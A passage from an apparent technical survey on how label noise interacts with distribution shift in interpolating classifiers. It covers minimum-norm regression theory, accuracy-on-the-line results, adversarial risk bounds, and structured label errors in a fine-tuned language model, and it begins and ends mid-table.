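| Market B | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The miscopied labels added more errors at market B than at home, but not at market A. Market A has the larger gap at p = 0.2 because the classifier was already bad there. Labelling errors can do more damage on shifted inputs when fitting the noise makes a classifier more sensitive to irrelevant features, which *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) analyses.

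Hendrycks and Dietterich made a similar subtraction for networks trained on clean labels, subtracting each network's error on ordinary images from its error on corrupted ones. They found no real gain in robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets, and possibly a small loss. ResNet-50 had on average 77% of AlexNet's error on corrupted images, but its error on ordinary images was also much lower, at 23.9% against 43.5%.

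The extra sensitivity combines four measured errors, so it is less precise than any one of them. Calculating the gap between the two test errors separately for each trained classifier helps, because a classifier that does poorly on one test set often does poorly on the other. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, five runs at flip probability 0 and five at p give the extra sensitivity a standard error of 0.01 · √(2/5), or about 0.006.

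In *Noise-Aware Generalization*, Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) train networks on noisy labels and test them on both in-distribution and shifted images. They point out that earlier benchmarks covered at most two of noisy training labels, in-distribution tests and shifted tests. In one experiment, they swapped 30% of the labels within pairs of similar handwritten digits, such as 3 and 5, and trained a network on the digits rotated by four different angles. With one method of correcting labels during training, about 76% of the labels were right, roughly what the swaps alone would leave. With their own method, 98% were right, and accuracy was about ten percentage points higher on both kinds of test. The two methods are a little like two points on a flip probability sweep, and between them the extra sensitivity to label noise on shifted inputs, compared with in-distribution ones, is close to zero.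 But the experiment is only weak evidence about interpolating classifiers, because both methods try to avoid fitting wrong labels.

### Ceiling effects

The shifted curve usually starts higher, so it has less room to rise before it reaches chance. This alone can make the extra sensitivity negative. Take a sampler, which copies the recorded label of one similar training example. The formula for its error applies to any test set, with that test set's own intercept, and can be rearranged as

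e(p) = e(0) + p · K/(K − 1) · [(K − 1)/K − e(0)].

The expression in square brackets is the room left at p = 0, so label noise uses up the same share of the room on every test set. Subtracting the two increases gives

extra sensitivity = −p · K/(K − 1) · [e′(0) − e(0)],

which is negative whenever there is a positive shift penalty. Suppose a two-class sampler has an error of 0.05 at home and 0.35 at another market. At p = 0.2, the errors are 0.23 and 0.41. They have risen by 0.18 and 0.06, so the extra sensitivity is −0.12, although the classifier copies wrong labels equally often at both markets. At p = 0.5, every classifier that learns only from the labels is at chance on both test sets, and the extra sensitivity is exactly minus the shift penalty.

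Statisticians call this extra sensitivity an interaction between label noise and the choice of test set. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor*, simulated experiments with two factors and a bounded measurement. Ceiling effects caused standard tests to miss real interactions, and one common test also produced false positives.

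Dividing each increase in error by the gap between 0.5 and the error at p = 0 removes the effect for a sampler. The result is 0.4 for both markets above. For other classifiers, the two scales can disagree. If the error rises from 0.05 to 0.15 on the original inputs and from 0.35 to 0.42 on the shifted inputs, the extra sensitivity is −0.03, yet the increase is 22% of the gap on the original inputs and 47% on the shifted inputs.

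Economists have the same difficulty with difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) shows that, except under restrictive conditions, the assumption behind such a study can hold for wages in dollars but fail for their logarithms. It also shows that recoding an outcome with only two values does not cause this problem. Each prediction is such an outcome, since it is either right or wrong. The problem in a sweep comes from rescaling error rates, which are averages of many predictions.

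A positive extra sensitivity is easier to interpret than a negative one. If the shifted curve starts higher and still rises by more, it also rises by a larger share of the room it had left, so both scales agree. A negative value requires comparing the shares before concluding that noise does less harm on shifted inputs.

### The minimum-norm interpolator

The most detailed theory of this design is for linear regression. In their 2024 work, Mallinar and colleagues study a model that predicts a number w · x from D measurements, with fewer training examples than measurements. Many weight vectors w then fit every training label. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them:

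w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where X is the n-by-D table of training inputs and y is the list of labels. Bartlett and colleagues' condition for benign overfitting separates a few major directions, in which the inputs vary a lot, from a great many minor directions, in which they vary little.

Let λᵢ be the variance of the training inputs in direction i, in decreasing order, and let the first k directions be the major ones. The effective rank of the rest is

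R = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ², with both sums over i > k.

R measures the effective number of minor directions. A thousand minor directions with equal variance give R = 1,000. If one of them has a variance of 1 and the other 999 have a variance of 0.001, R is only about 4.

The excess squared error due to label noise is called the variance, and here it is in units of the noise variance. A rough derivation takes three steps:

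1. In a major direction, the interpolator behaves like ordinary regression. Label noise gives the weight a variance of about 1/(nλᵢ). Test inputs vary by λᵢ in that direction, so the error it causes is λᵢ · 1/(nλᵢ) = 1/n. The k major directions together contribute k/n.
2. Let Λ be the sum of λᵢ over the minor directions. Seen only in these directions, training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other and have squared lengths close to Λ. The noise then gives each weight a variance of about nλᵢ/Λ².
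3. Multiplying by λᵢ again and adding up gives n · Σ λᵢ²/Λ², which is n/R.

The total is therefore

in-distribution variance ≈ k/n + n/R.

Overfitting is benign if both terms vanish as n grows. This requires many more examples than major directions, and many more effective minor directions than examples.

Now suppose that the test inputs vary α times as much as the training inputs in each major direction and β times as much in each minor one. Training has not changed, so neither have the weights. Only the test variance in steps 1 and 3 is different, which gives

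shifted variance ≈ α(k/n) + β(n/R).

Both formulas are correct up to constant factors. They leave out the bias, the error that remains without label noise, because it was negligible in the simulations. Without the bias, there is no shift penalty, and the extra sensitivity, measured in squared error, is the difference between the two variances multiplied by the noise variance.

### Beneficial and malignant shifts

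Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if the excess error is lower on shifted inputs than on ordinary ones, and malignant if it is higher. The shift lowers the variance if α and β are both at most 1 and at least one is below 1. It raises the variance if both are at least 1 and at least one is above 1. If one is above 1 and the other below, the outcome depends on which term is larger.

In one example, k/n = 0.1, α = 2 and β = 0.1, so the test inputs vary twice as much in the major directions and a tenth as much in the minor ones.

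| n/R | In-distribution variance | Shifted variance | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | Beneficial |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 | Malignant |

With n/R = 0.5, most of the noise error comes from the minor directions, and the shift nearly removes it. With n/R = 0.01, there was hardly any error in the minor directions to remove, so the doubling in the major ones decides the outcome. The switch comes where

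n/R = |α − 1|/|1 − β| · k/n,

or n/R ≈ 0.11 in this example. Above this value Mallinar and colleagues call the model mildly overparameterized, and well below it severely overparameterized. Since the variances are known only up to constant factors, the formulas can't settle cases close to the switch.

In a simulation with n = 60, k = 10 and the same α and β, the shift changed from beneficial to malignant as D increased. The formula predicts the switch near D = 330. Simulations with other eigenvalues, including ones that cause tempered or catastrophic overfitting, also produced both kinds of shift. A clear switch was harder to reach in those simulations, and with n = 50, even 2,000 dimensions were not quite enough.

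Earlier work on the case where n and D grow at the same rate tied the effect of a shift to the total variance of the inputs. A shift was malignant if it raised the total and beneficial if it lowered it. Mallinar and colleagues constructed a counterexample with n = 500, D = 4,900 and 70 major directions. Their shift raised the variance by 12.5% in the major directions and cut it by 35% in the minor ones. The total rose slightly, but the shift was still beneficial, and the benefit grew with label noise.

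Extra minor directions also protect against shifts. If R is 100 times n, a tenfold increase in the minor directions adds only about 0.1 to the variance. The extra directions do not protect against a large α, because R does not appear in the first term.

The derivation assumes that the shift only stretches or shrinks the data along its existing directions, which means that the covariance matrices of the training and test inputs commute. Tilting a camera would break this assumption because it mixes the directions. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, criticise the assumption as a restrictive special case and prove an upper bound for any covariance of the test inputs. Their bound has the same two terms, k/n and n/R, each multiplied by a factor that measures the shift. These factors reduce to α and β when the directions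 stay the same. In the minor directions, the bound depends only on the overall size of the test inputs' variation, not on how it is spread among them.

Tang and colleagues also examine cases where that variation is large. In one constructed case, the excess error of ridge regression shrinks no faster than 1/√n at any ridge strength. The excess error of principal component regression, which estimates the major directions and ignores the rest, shrinks at the rate 1/n. Leaving constants aside, these rates give 0.01 for ridge regression and 0.0001 for principal component regression at n = 10,000. Principal component regression does better because it puts no weight on directions where test inputs might vary unexpectedly, but it requires that the true rule depend only on the major directions. It also does not interpolate, so it falls outside the class of models that a sweep of interpolating classifiers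 studies.

### Regression theory and classification sweeps

All of this concerns squared error, which does not determine how many inputs a classifier gets wrong. Halving every measurement of every test mango gives α = β = 1/4, which is a strongly beneficial shift under the theory, but no score changes sign, so the classifier gets the same mangoes wrong as before.

Classification error therefore depends on the variation due to noise relative to the useful signal. A shift that shrinks the minor directions and leaves the major ones unchanged should still help, since it removes noise from the score without removing much signal. Experiments are needed to check whether this happens on real images.

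### Dogs, trucks, blur and noise

Mallinar and colleagues fitted the minimum-norm interpolator to the 3,072 pixel values of dog and truck images from CIFAR-10, with each training label flipped with probability p. They tested it on ordinary images and on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise. Blur reduces variation by smoothing away fine detail, while pixel noise adds variation in the minor directions. The theory therefore predicts that blur is beneficial and pixel noise malignant.

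Both predictions held at n = 1,000, with 50 runs per point. The interpolator was more accurate on blurred images than on ordinary ones, and less accurate on images with added pixel noise. This is probably because it had stored the wrong labels in fine detail, which blurring removes from the test images. The experiment broke two assumptions of the theory, since real blur and noise do not exactly preserve the directions of the data and no linear rule generated the labels.

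A second set of sweeps used n = 500, 1,000 and 2,000 at medium corruption severity. The table shows the excess classification error before any labels are flipped. The room left for this error to rise before reaching chance assumes a Bayes error of zero, so chance is an excess error of 0.5.

| n | Blur, p = 0 | Pixel noise, p = 0 | Difference | Room left, blur | Room left, pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
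| 500 | 0.252 | 0.313 | 0.061 | 0.248 | 0.187 |
| 2,000 | 0.303 | 0.467 | 0.164 | 0.197 | 0.033 |

Errors were higher with more training data, which is typical of an interpolator without a ridge when the number of training examples, n, approaches the number of features, D. Fewer weight vectors then fit all the labels, and even the shortest one becomes long and erratic. At n = 500, the labels constrain the weights far less, and results on the test sets are also more similar. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that overparameterization makes the interpolator more robust at every noise level.

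The differences in the table are shift penalties, since no labels are flipped at p = 0. The larger penalty at n = 2,000 shows greater sensitivity to image corruption. Because error has a ceiling, flipping labels at n = 2,000 can raise the error on images with pixel noise by at most 3.3 percentage points, while the error on blurred images can rise by almost 20. The two curves therefore have to approach each other as p increases, and anyone who looked only at the increases would conclude that label noise hardly matters on the worst test set.

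Mallinar and colleagues also ran two tests that combined the corruptions. In the first, they applied both blur and pixel noise to the test images, which lowered the variation in the major directions and raised it in the minor ones. This shift helped under severe overparameterization and hurt under mild overparameterization, as the theory predicts. The paper's main text gives n = 500 as the mild case and n = 2,000 as the severe one, but its own formula implies the reverse. In the second test, they blurred the images and then added noise only in the 200 directions with the highest variance. This reversed the outcomes, again as predicted. With mild overparameterization, the interpolator did better on these images than on ordinary ones, even though their total variation was larger.

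### When the linear classifier does not interpolate

With more training images than pixels, no weight vector fits all the noisy labels, so ordinary least squares finds the best approximate fit. In this setting, more data lowers the error. Mallinar and colleagues ran the same sweeps here. They describe the results as nearly catastrophic on images with pixel noise, more benign on blurred images, and tempered on ordinary images, where the error rose almost linearly with p.

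These words describe the curves at finite n, but the three classes are defined by limits, where the curves would probably look quite different. As n grows with D fixed, the influence of label noise on least squares disappears, so if the model includes a constant term, its classifications approach those of the best linear fit to the clean labels for every p below 1/2. The in-distribution curve would become flat but still count as tempered, because a linear rule cannot tell all dogs from all trucks. The remaining error would come from underfitting.

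"Catastrophic" is also a misleading description of a single test set. The same trained classifier falls into three different categories depending on the test images, and near-chance error on images with pixel noise may be present before any training label is flipped. If a "catastrophic" curve starts near 0.5, its extra sensitivity to label noise is negative because the error is already near its ceiling.

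### Neural networks under the same shifts

For neural networks, the input dimension again seems to matter more than the number of weights. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on n = 200 synthetic examples until they almost exactly fitted the noisy labels, which were numbers rather than classes. With input dimension D = 2,000, the networks behaved like the minimum-norm interpolator. The theory's "beneficial" shift lowered the error and its "malignant" shift raised it. With D = 20, both shifts raised the error, though the "beneficial" one raised it less. Hidden layers of 512 and 2,048 units gave the same pattern.

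The ResNet-18 sweep on all ten classes of CIFAR-10 resembles the D = 20 case in that n is much larger than D, even though the network has about 11.7 million weights. The error was higher on both blurred and noisy images than on ordinary ones, but blur raised it less. So a shift that helps a linear interpolator can hurt an ordinary image network, and the theory correctly predicts only which of the two shifts is worse.

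It is unknown how much of that damage comes from wrong labels. Without a point at p = 0, the sweep cannot measure either the shift penalty or the extra sensitivity. It can only show whether the gaps between the curves widen or narrow from p = 0.1 onward, and those gaps must close by p = 0.9, where every curve is at chance. Runs at p = 0 would take far less compute than the runs at high p.

The choice of corruptions also limits the evidence. Mallinar and colleagues picked blur and pixel noise because their effects on the variance of the images matched the two cases in the theory. They are therefore good tests of the mechanism but a poor sample of the shifts a classifier might encounter. Fog, changes in contrast, or photographs from a different camera could alter the major and minor directions in ways that the factors α and β describe poorly.

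### Adding data from the shifted distribution

In the two-test-set design, the model never trains on shifted inputs, but a few labelled examples from the new distribution are often available. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, extend the theory to this case. They first fit the minimum-norm interpolator to the original data, then find the weight vector closest to it that fits every example from the new distribution.

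This second step keeps what the model learned from the original data wherever the new examples give no information. It also keeps some of the original label noise. For inputs that vary equally in all directions, with the same true rule w* in both datasets, the formulas are short. Let n₀ be the number of new examples, n the number of original ones and s² the noise variance of the original labels. Compared with training only on the new examples, starting from the original data changes the expected excess squared error in two ways:

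- the bias falls by (1 − n₀/D) · (n/D) · ‖w*‖²;
- the variance rises by (1 − n₀/D) · s² · n/(D − n − 1).

With D = 1,000, n₀ = 100, n = 300 and ‖w*‖ = 1, including the original data lowers the bias by 0.27 and raises the variance by 0.39s². The original data therefore help as long as s² is below about 0.7. With noisier labels, it is better to train only on the few samples from the new distribution.

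Kim and colleagues also identify covariate shifts, which they call "free-lunch" shifts, that reduce this harm while keeping the benefit. Their experiments include datasets whose directions differ, so the results do not depend on commuting covariances. The theory is still about squared error. A sweep of such two-step models would need two flip probabilities, one each for the original and new labels, because the final model reproduces every new label but no longer has to reproduce the original ones.

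## Harm from label noise that in-distribution error does not show

A model's accuracy on ordinary, in-distribution test inputs often predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large image networks, and plotted shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Fitting wrong labels can break this pattern, so in-distribution accuracy is not a reliable substitute for testing on shifted inputs. In some experiments, the models with the best in-distribution accuracy had the worst shifted accuracy.

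### Accuracy on the line

The line is straightest when both accuracies are transformed with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the Gaussian probability function Φ:

Φ⁻¹(1 − e′) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(1 − e),

where e is the in-distribution error, e′ is the shifted error, and a and b depend on the shift. The table gives R², the share of the variation in transformed shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test set | Models | R² |
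|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A new set collected in much the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New camera locations, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

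Changing the size of the training set or the length of training changed the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models but kept them on the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to shifted accuracy. This relationship was weak on tissue slides from a new hospital, where models with 95% in-distribution accuracy had anything from 50% (chance) to 95% shifted accuracy. It was also weak for images with Gaussian pixel noise.

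Label noise can raise error more on shifted inputs than on in-distribution inputs even when models stay on the line. With a = −0.5 and b = 1, for example, when e rises from 5% to 20%, e′ rises from 13% to 37%, which is 9 percentage points more than the increase in e.

Later work questions how much the pattern proves. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard shifted test sets and found coherent subsets of images on which the pattern fails, even though it holds when all the images are pooled. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that test sets that show the pattern leave out the harmful shifts they are supposed to measure.

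### Reversal under label noise

*Accuracy on the wrong line* reports two image experiments in which the relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy reversed. In the first, networks classified MNIST digits as below 5 or not. The experimenters flipped some labels and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They trained networks 16 to 2,048 units wide to zero training error. In the shifted test set, colour was less closely tied to the label. At the two lower noise rates, networks with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher shifted accuracy, but at the two higher rates they had lower shifted accuracy.

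The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of site, such as military facilities and places of worship. In the training data, 90% of the images followed a fixed pairing of world region and label, so region was a useful shortcut. The shifted test images were from later years and did not follow this pairing. The experimenters fine-tuned about 400 pretrained networks. The noisy runs used a noise probability of 0.5, which still leaves information in the labels when there are five classes.

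| Training labels | Network fits every label | Relation between the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Yes | Negative |
| Clean | Yes | Positive |
| Noisy | No | Positive, but weaker than with clean labels |

Neither the shortcut alone nor noisy labels that the networks had not fully fitted reversed the relation. In other runs with noisy labels but no shortcut linking region to label, the two accuracies were almost unrelated. The negative relation therefore seems to require both the shortcut and the fitted noise. The networks that did not interpolate were also narrower, more strongly regularised or stopped early, so the comparison between the first and third rows does not isolate the effect of interpolation.

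### Which labels the in-distribution accuracy uses

The paper states that the in-distribution test labels are clean for a separate simulation, but does not say whether they are clean for the two image experiments. If the flips are independent of the image, noise in the test labels does not affect the direction of the relation, because at a fixed p below the no-information level, classifiers rank in the same order by error on noisy labels as on clean ones.

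In the digit experiment, however, the order of the steps suggests that the colours follow the recorded labels, including the wrong ones. Colour then carries information about which labels are wrong, so a network that relies on it scores higher on noisy test labels and may score lower on clean ones. Scoring on noisy test labels could therefore explain part of the reversal. The satellite experiment is better evidence if its label flips do not depend on the region.

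Both experiments also compare different networks at the same noise level, whereas a sweep varies the noise level. The experiments show that in-distribution accuracy can be a bad guide for choosing among interpolating networks, but they do not measure how fast error under distribution shift rises with the flip probability p.

### Memorising through irrelevant features

The linear classifier with 100,000 measurements per mango shows how fitting wrong labels can do hidden harm. Suppose only ten of the measurements differ on average between good and bad mangoes. To fit the 100 miscopied labels, the classifier gives each of the other measurements a small weight, averaging 0.00016 in absolute value. These measurements vary at random in ordinary mangoes, so their contributions nearly cancel and move a new mango's score by only about 0.06 from its usual value near 1 or −1.

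Now suppose that mangoes from another market differ by 0.063 standard deviations in every irrelevant measurement, always in the direction that lowers the score. The contributions then add up:

100,000 × 0.00016 × 0.063 ≈ 1.

Good mangoes now score around zero, so the classifier gets about half of them wrong. If the shift is twice as large, the classifier labels nearly every mango as bad. Without the miscopied labels, this hand-built classifier gives the irrelevant measurements no weight, so the shift has no effect.

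The change in score depends heavily on the direction of the shift. If each measurement moved by the same amount but up or down at random, the score would change by only about 0.004.

### The theorem and its three conditions

*Accuracy on the wrong line* proves a general version for linear classifiers. The shift must leave the relevant measurements alone and move the irrelevant ones independently of each other. Let k be the number of irrelevant measurements with a nonzero weight. The conditions are:

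- **Sensitivity.** Each of the k weights has an absolute value between τ and M.
- **Misalignment.** The average shift lowers the score by at least γ times the sum of these absolute values.
- **Small margin.** No input classified as positive has a score above τγk.

An input classified as positive then becomes negative after the shift with probability at least

1 − exp( −k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) ),

where C is the largest positive score and σ measures how much the shift varies between inputs. With k = 400, weights between 0.02 and 0.04, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.3 and C = 1, the probability is above 99.9%.

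The sensitivity condition is mild because the proof depends only on the sum of the absolute weights and the sum of their squares, so a few tiny weights would not matter. A corollary also relaxes the margin condition by applying the bound only to inputs with small enough scores. In the paper's simulation, the share of such inputs was close to the actual shifted error.

Misalignment is much more restrictive. In the simulation, only one of the 300 measurements was relevant, and 20% of the training labels were wrong. The experimenters shifted each irrelevant measurement in the test inputs by 0.25, in the direction opposite to the sign of the classifier's weight on it. Each classifier therefore had its own, nearly worst-case shifted test set, whereas the two-test-set design uses the same shifted set for all classifiers. The shift also lowered all scores by nearly the same amount, so moving the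 classification threshold would undo most of the damage.

The paper argues that a real shift is unlikely to be exactly at right angles to the weights, and that even a slight deviation is enough to cause this harm. Its own experiment gives reason to doubt the second claim. The two accuracies were negatively related when the shift was within 45 degrees of the worst direction, but became positively related as the angle approached 90 degrees. In 299 dimensions, a direction chosen without regard to the classifier is typically within about three degrees of a right angle to the weights. A real shift is therefore most likely to cause this harm when it changes something the classifier uses systematically, such as colour or region.

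### Why more data can make the shifted error worse

A longer notebook contains more miscopied labels, and fitting each of them adds weight to the irrelevant measurements. In the 100,000-measurement example, the sum of the absolute weights is about 1.6√(pn). It doubles from 16 to 32 when n grows from 1,000 to 4,000, so a shift half as large is enough to bring good mangoes' scores down to zero. The random movement in ordinary mangoes' scores grows from 0.06 to 0.13, but is still harmless. A classifier that has to learn the relevant weights from data also learns them better as n grows, so its error on ordinary mangoes can fall while its error on shifted mangoes rises.

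In the simulation, larger training sets improved in-distribution accuracy at every noise level, but they lowered accuracy on shifted data when labels were noisy. With clean labels, both accuracies improved.

This can't continue forever in a linear classifier with a fixed number of measurements, because the classifier eventually has too few weights to fit all the wrong labels. The result also depends on the kind of shift. In a different simulation, Qiao and Low (2024, *Understanding Domain Generalization*) found that more data reduced every test error despite label noise. Their shift changed how often a shortcut agreed with the label and did not change the irrelevant measurements.

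### Worst-case changes to each input

The worst-case error is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified by choosing a separate change for each one, moving it a distance of at most h. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves a lower bound on this error for any interpolating classifier, whatever the training method.

The argument is short. Cover the space of inputs with N balls of radius h/2. If n is large enough, every ball that contains a reasonable share of the inputs also contains a mislabelled training example. An interpolating classifier is wrong at that example, and every other input in the ball is within h of it. For two classes, the theorem requires

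n ≥ (8N/p) · log(2N/δ),

and then the worst-case error is at least 1/4 with probability 1 − δ. It assumes that inputs stay within a bounded region, that correct labels are certain, and that flips are independent of the input.

If mangoes are described by colour and softness and h = 0.1 in each measurement, a hundred small squares cover all possible mangoes. At p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem then needs about 66,000 training mangoes, but the danger becomes serious with far fewer. If mangoes are spread evenly, each miscopied one endangers about 4% of the others, so the 100 miscopied mangoes in the original notebook together endanger about 98%. This is true even of the dotted map, which has no clean error.

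In high dimensions, the required n is extremely large. For MNIST's 784 pixels and h = 0.2, it is more than 10^500, yet networks trained on 50,000 images already become more vulnerable when some labels are wrong. Paleka and Sanyal show that no general theorem could lower the required n much, because for some high-dimensional data, robust interpolating classifiers exist even when n grows exponentially with D.

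The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend on how they fit wrong labels. In CIFAR-10 results that Paleka and Sanyal cite, raising p from 0.1 to 0.7 reduced the change to the images needed to cause 80% worst-case error from about 0.004 to 0.001. The covering argument could explain these numbers only if the images varied in fewer than two dimensions. One possible explanation is that networks create wide regions of wrong predictions just outside the range of natural images, where an ordinary test set has no examples.

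The kind of label noise matters too. An interpolating network trained on CIFAR-10 with human annotators' mistakes, which affected about 9% of labels, was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. Uniform flips at the same rate reduced robustness more. The images that annotators mislabelled tended to be unusual, so fewer other images were close to them.

### Do special training methods help?

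Domain generalization methods train a model on data from several sources and are designed to make it ignore features whose relation to the label differs between sources. Qiao and Low tested whether these methods beat ordinary training when labels are noisy. Their theory explains why label noise makes a model more likely to rely on shortcuts.

Suppose sellers put red stickers on 90% of good mangoes and 10% of bad ones. A classifier can follow the fruit's own properties or the sticker, and it must memorise every training label that its rule gets wrong. The table gives the number of labels to memorise for n = 1,000.

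| p | Fruit rule | Sticker rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 260 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 420 | 20 |

If the sticker agrees with the correct label with probability g, the sticker rule requires memorising n(1 − g)(1 − 2p) more labels than the other rule, where n is the number of training examples and p is the flip probability. Memorising a label makes the weight vector longer, and gradient descent favours short ones. Without flips, the extra memorisation is a large disadvantage for the sticker rule. With flips, both rules require a lot of memorisation, so gradient descent can favour the sticker rule if that rule requires smaller weights before any memorisation. The number of extra labels also grows with n, which helps to explain why more data reduced every error in the simulation.

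In that simulation, the shortcut was right for 99% of training examples. As p rose, error increased much more on inputs where the shortcut was wrong than on other inputs. Those inputs made up 1% of the training distribution, so getting all of them wrong would add at most one percentage point to the in-distribution error.

Qiao and Low then trained networks on coloured MNIST digits. Colour agreed with the correct label for 90% of the digits from one training source and 80% of those from the other, but for only 10% of the test digits. The table gives percentages.

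| Method | Test accuracy, p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.25 | Wrong labels memorised, p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1 | 77.8 | 39.5 | 74.5 |
| Mixup (trains on blends of examples) | 97.3 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 77.7 |
| GroupDRO (prioritises the source with the highest loss) | 97.3 | 84.5 | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| V-REx (penalises unequal losses between sources) | 96.7 | 84.1 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
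| IRM (favours features that work equally well in all sources) | 96.8 | 86.5 | 73.2 | 26.8 |

All five methods performed equally well without noise, but at p = 0.25 IRM was almost 34 points more accurate than ordinary training. Its penalty discourages the network from becoming confident about any training label, which makes individual wrong labels hard to memorise. IRM therefore helps by preventing interpolation. The estimate of its advantage is imprecise, with a standard error of 9 points over three trials.

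The advantage disappeared on real images. One dataset shows land and water birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. At p = 0.1, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 64.6% with ordinary training, 63.3% with IRM and 66.6% with V-REx. A second dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. At p = 0.25, accuracy there was 74.5% with ordinary training, 71.0% with IRM and 75.2% with Mixup.

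Label noise also did not clearly hurt the worst group of birds more than the test set as a whole. When p rose from 0 to 0.1, accuracy under ordinary training fell by 16.9 points on that group and 16.8 points on the whole test set. The worst group started closer to chance, so it lost a larger share of its accuracy above chance, but the gap is much smaller than expected from the simulation.

These real-data results provide little evidence about interpolating classifiers, because the networks were pretrained and, in the bird experiment, ordinary training with early stopping memorised only 28% of the wrong labels at p = 0.1. Methods that try to identify wrong labels directly may be more useful. On one collection of photographs from four sources, Wang and colleagues report 95.4% accuracy in distribution and 89.0% under distribution shift for their best method, compared with 88.5% and 84.6% for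 ordinary training.

### How far a flat in-distribution curve can be trusted

A flat, low curve on clean test labels is good evidence that wrong labels do little harm on new inputs from the same distribution, at that n. It also limits the harm under mild covariate shifts. If a shift makes no kind of input more than c times as common as before, then

e′ ≤ c · e,

because the inputs that the classifier gets wrong can become at most c times as common. The height of the curve matters here as much as its flatness. For c = 5, an in-distribution error of 1% guarantees a shifted error of at most 5%, while an error of 20% guarantees nothing.

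The guarantee weakens quickly when rare inputs become common. If a group grows from 1% of inputs to half of them, c is 50. A classifier that misclassifies all of this group and nothing else has an in-distribution error of 1% but a shifted error of 50%. An experimenter who expects such a change needs a separate error curve for the rare group. This usually requires a separate test set, because 10,000 ordinary inputs contain about 100 from the group. If the true error on the group is 20%, an estimate from 100 inputs has a standard error of four percentage points.

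For the mangoes with 100,000 measurements, c is extremely large. A small shift of 0.063 standard deviations in every measurement adds up to a distance of about 20 standard deviations, far outside the training distribution. The in-distribution curve does not show how much error such a shift causes, or how much an attacker who chooses the inputs could cause. The experimenter has to test the interpolating classifiers on those inputs directly, at p = 0 and at the expected noise level.

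## Structured label errors and fine-tuned language models

Nearly all the sweeps so far flip labels uniformly at random, but people's mistakes tend to follow a pattern. Someone sorting customer messages is more likely to file a login problem under "password" than under "billing". A curve made with uniform flips may therefore poorly predict how much harm real mistakes do. This matters for pretrained language models because engineers often fine-tune them (train them further for a specific task) on labels from hurried annotators or other models.

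### When wrong labels agree with one another

A K-by-K table T describes class-dependent noise, where T(i, j) is the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. Uniform noise is the special case with 1 − p on the diagonal and p/(K − 1) everywhere else. In input-dependent noise, these probabilities also vary between inputs of the same class. For both class-dependent and input-dependent noise, p is the average share of wrong labels.

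Suppose the shopper now sorts mangoes into unripe, ripe and overripe, with a third of the mangoes in each class. The table shows how many labels the careless friend must get wrong before a wrong label is as common as the correct one somewhere on the map.

| How the friend errs | Overall share of wrong labels needed |
|---|---|
| Picks either wrong class at random | 66.7% |
| Always confuses each class with one particular other class | 50% |
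| Only records unripe mangoes as ripe | 16.7% |
| Only does so for one unripe variety, 6% of all mangoes | 3% |

Unripe mangoes make up a third of the total, and in the third row half of them are labelled "ripe". Beyond that point, more data does not help, because most of the mangoes similar to an unripe one have the wrong label. At an overall p of 20%, the friend has mislabelled 60% of the unripe mangoes. A vote among many neighbours then gets every unripe mango wrong, for a clean error of 33%. One-nearest-neighbour copies single labels, so it errs on only 20%. A procedure that is benign under uniform noise can therefore be above the line of slope one when the label errors are concentrated in one class.

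Agreement between errors also matters below these thresholds. With 40% of labels wrong in every class, a vote among five neighbours, with ties broken at random, misclassifies 23% of mangoes if the wrong labels are split evenly between two classes and 32% if they all name the same class. One-nearest-neighbour misclassifies 40% in both cases. Uniform flips therefore predict a sampler's total error fairly well, though not which classes are affected. However, they can badly underestimate the harm to a classifier that averages over many labels.

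### A sweep on a 395-million-parameter encoder

Khan and Misri (2026) compare the two kinds of noise on their pretrained model, Laya. Given a message and a question with listed answers, such as which department should handle a ticket, Laya assigns each answer a probability. A larger language model wrote all the messages, and a message was kept only if a second pass, without access to the intended answer, picked the same one. This left 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items.

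For confusable-pair noise, Khan and Misri replaced each flipped label with its fixed partner, the wrong answer that received the highest probability from models trained on clean labels. The table compares the results with a line of slope one and with a simple classifier that uses word and character counts and was trained on the same wrong labels. Accuracy on clean labels was 86.9% for Laya and 85.9% for the simple classifier.

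| Noise | Labels actually wrong | Laya's loss (points) | Loss on a line of slope one | Simple classifier's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
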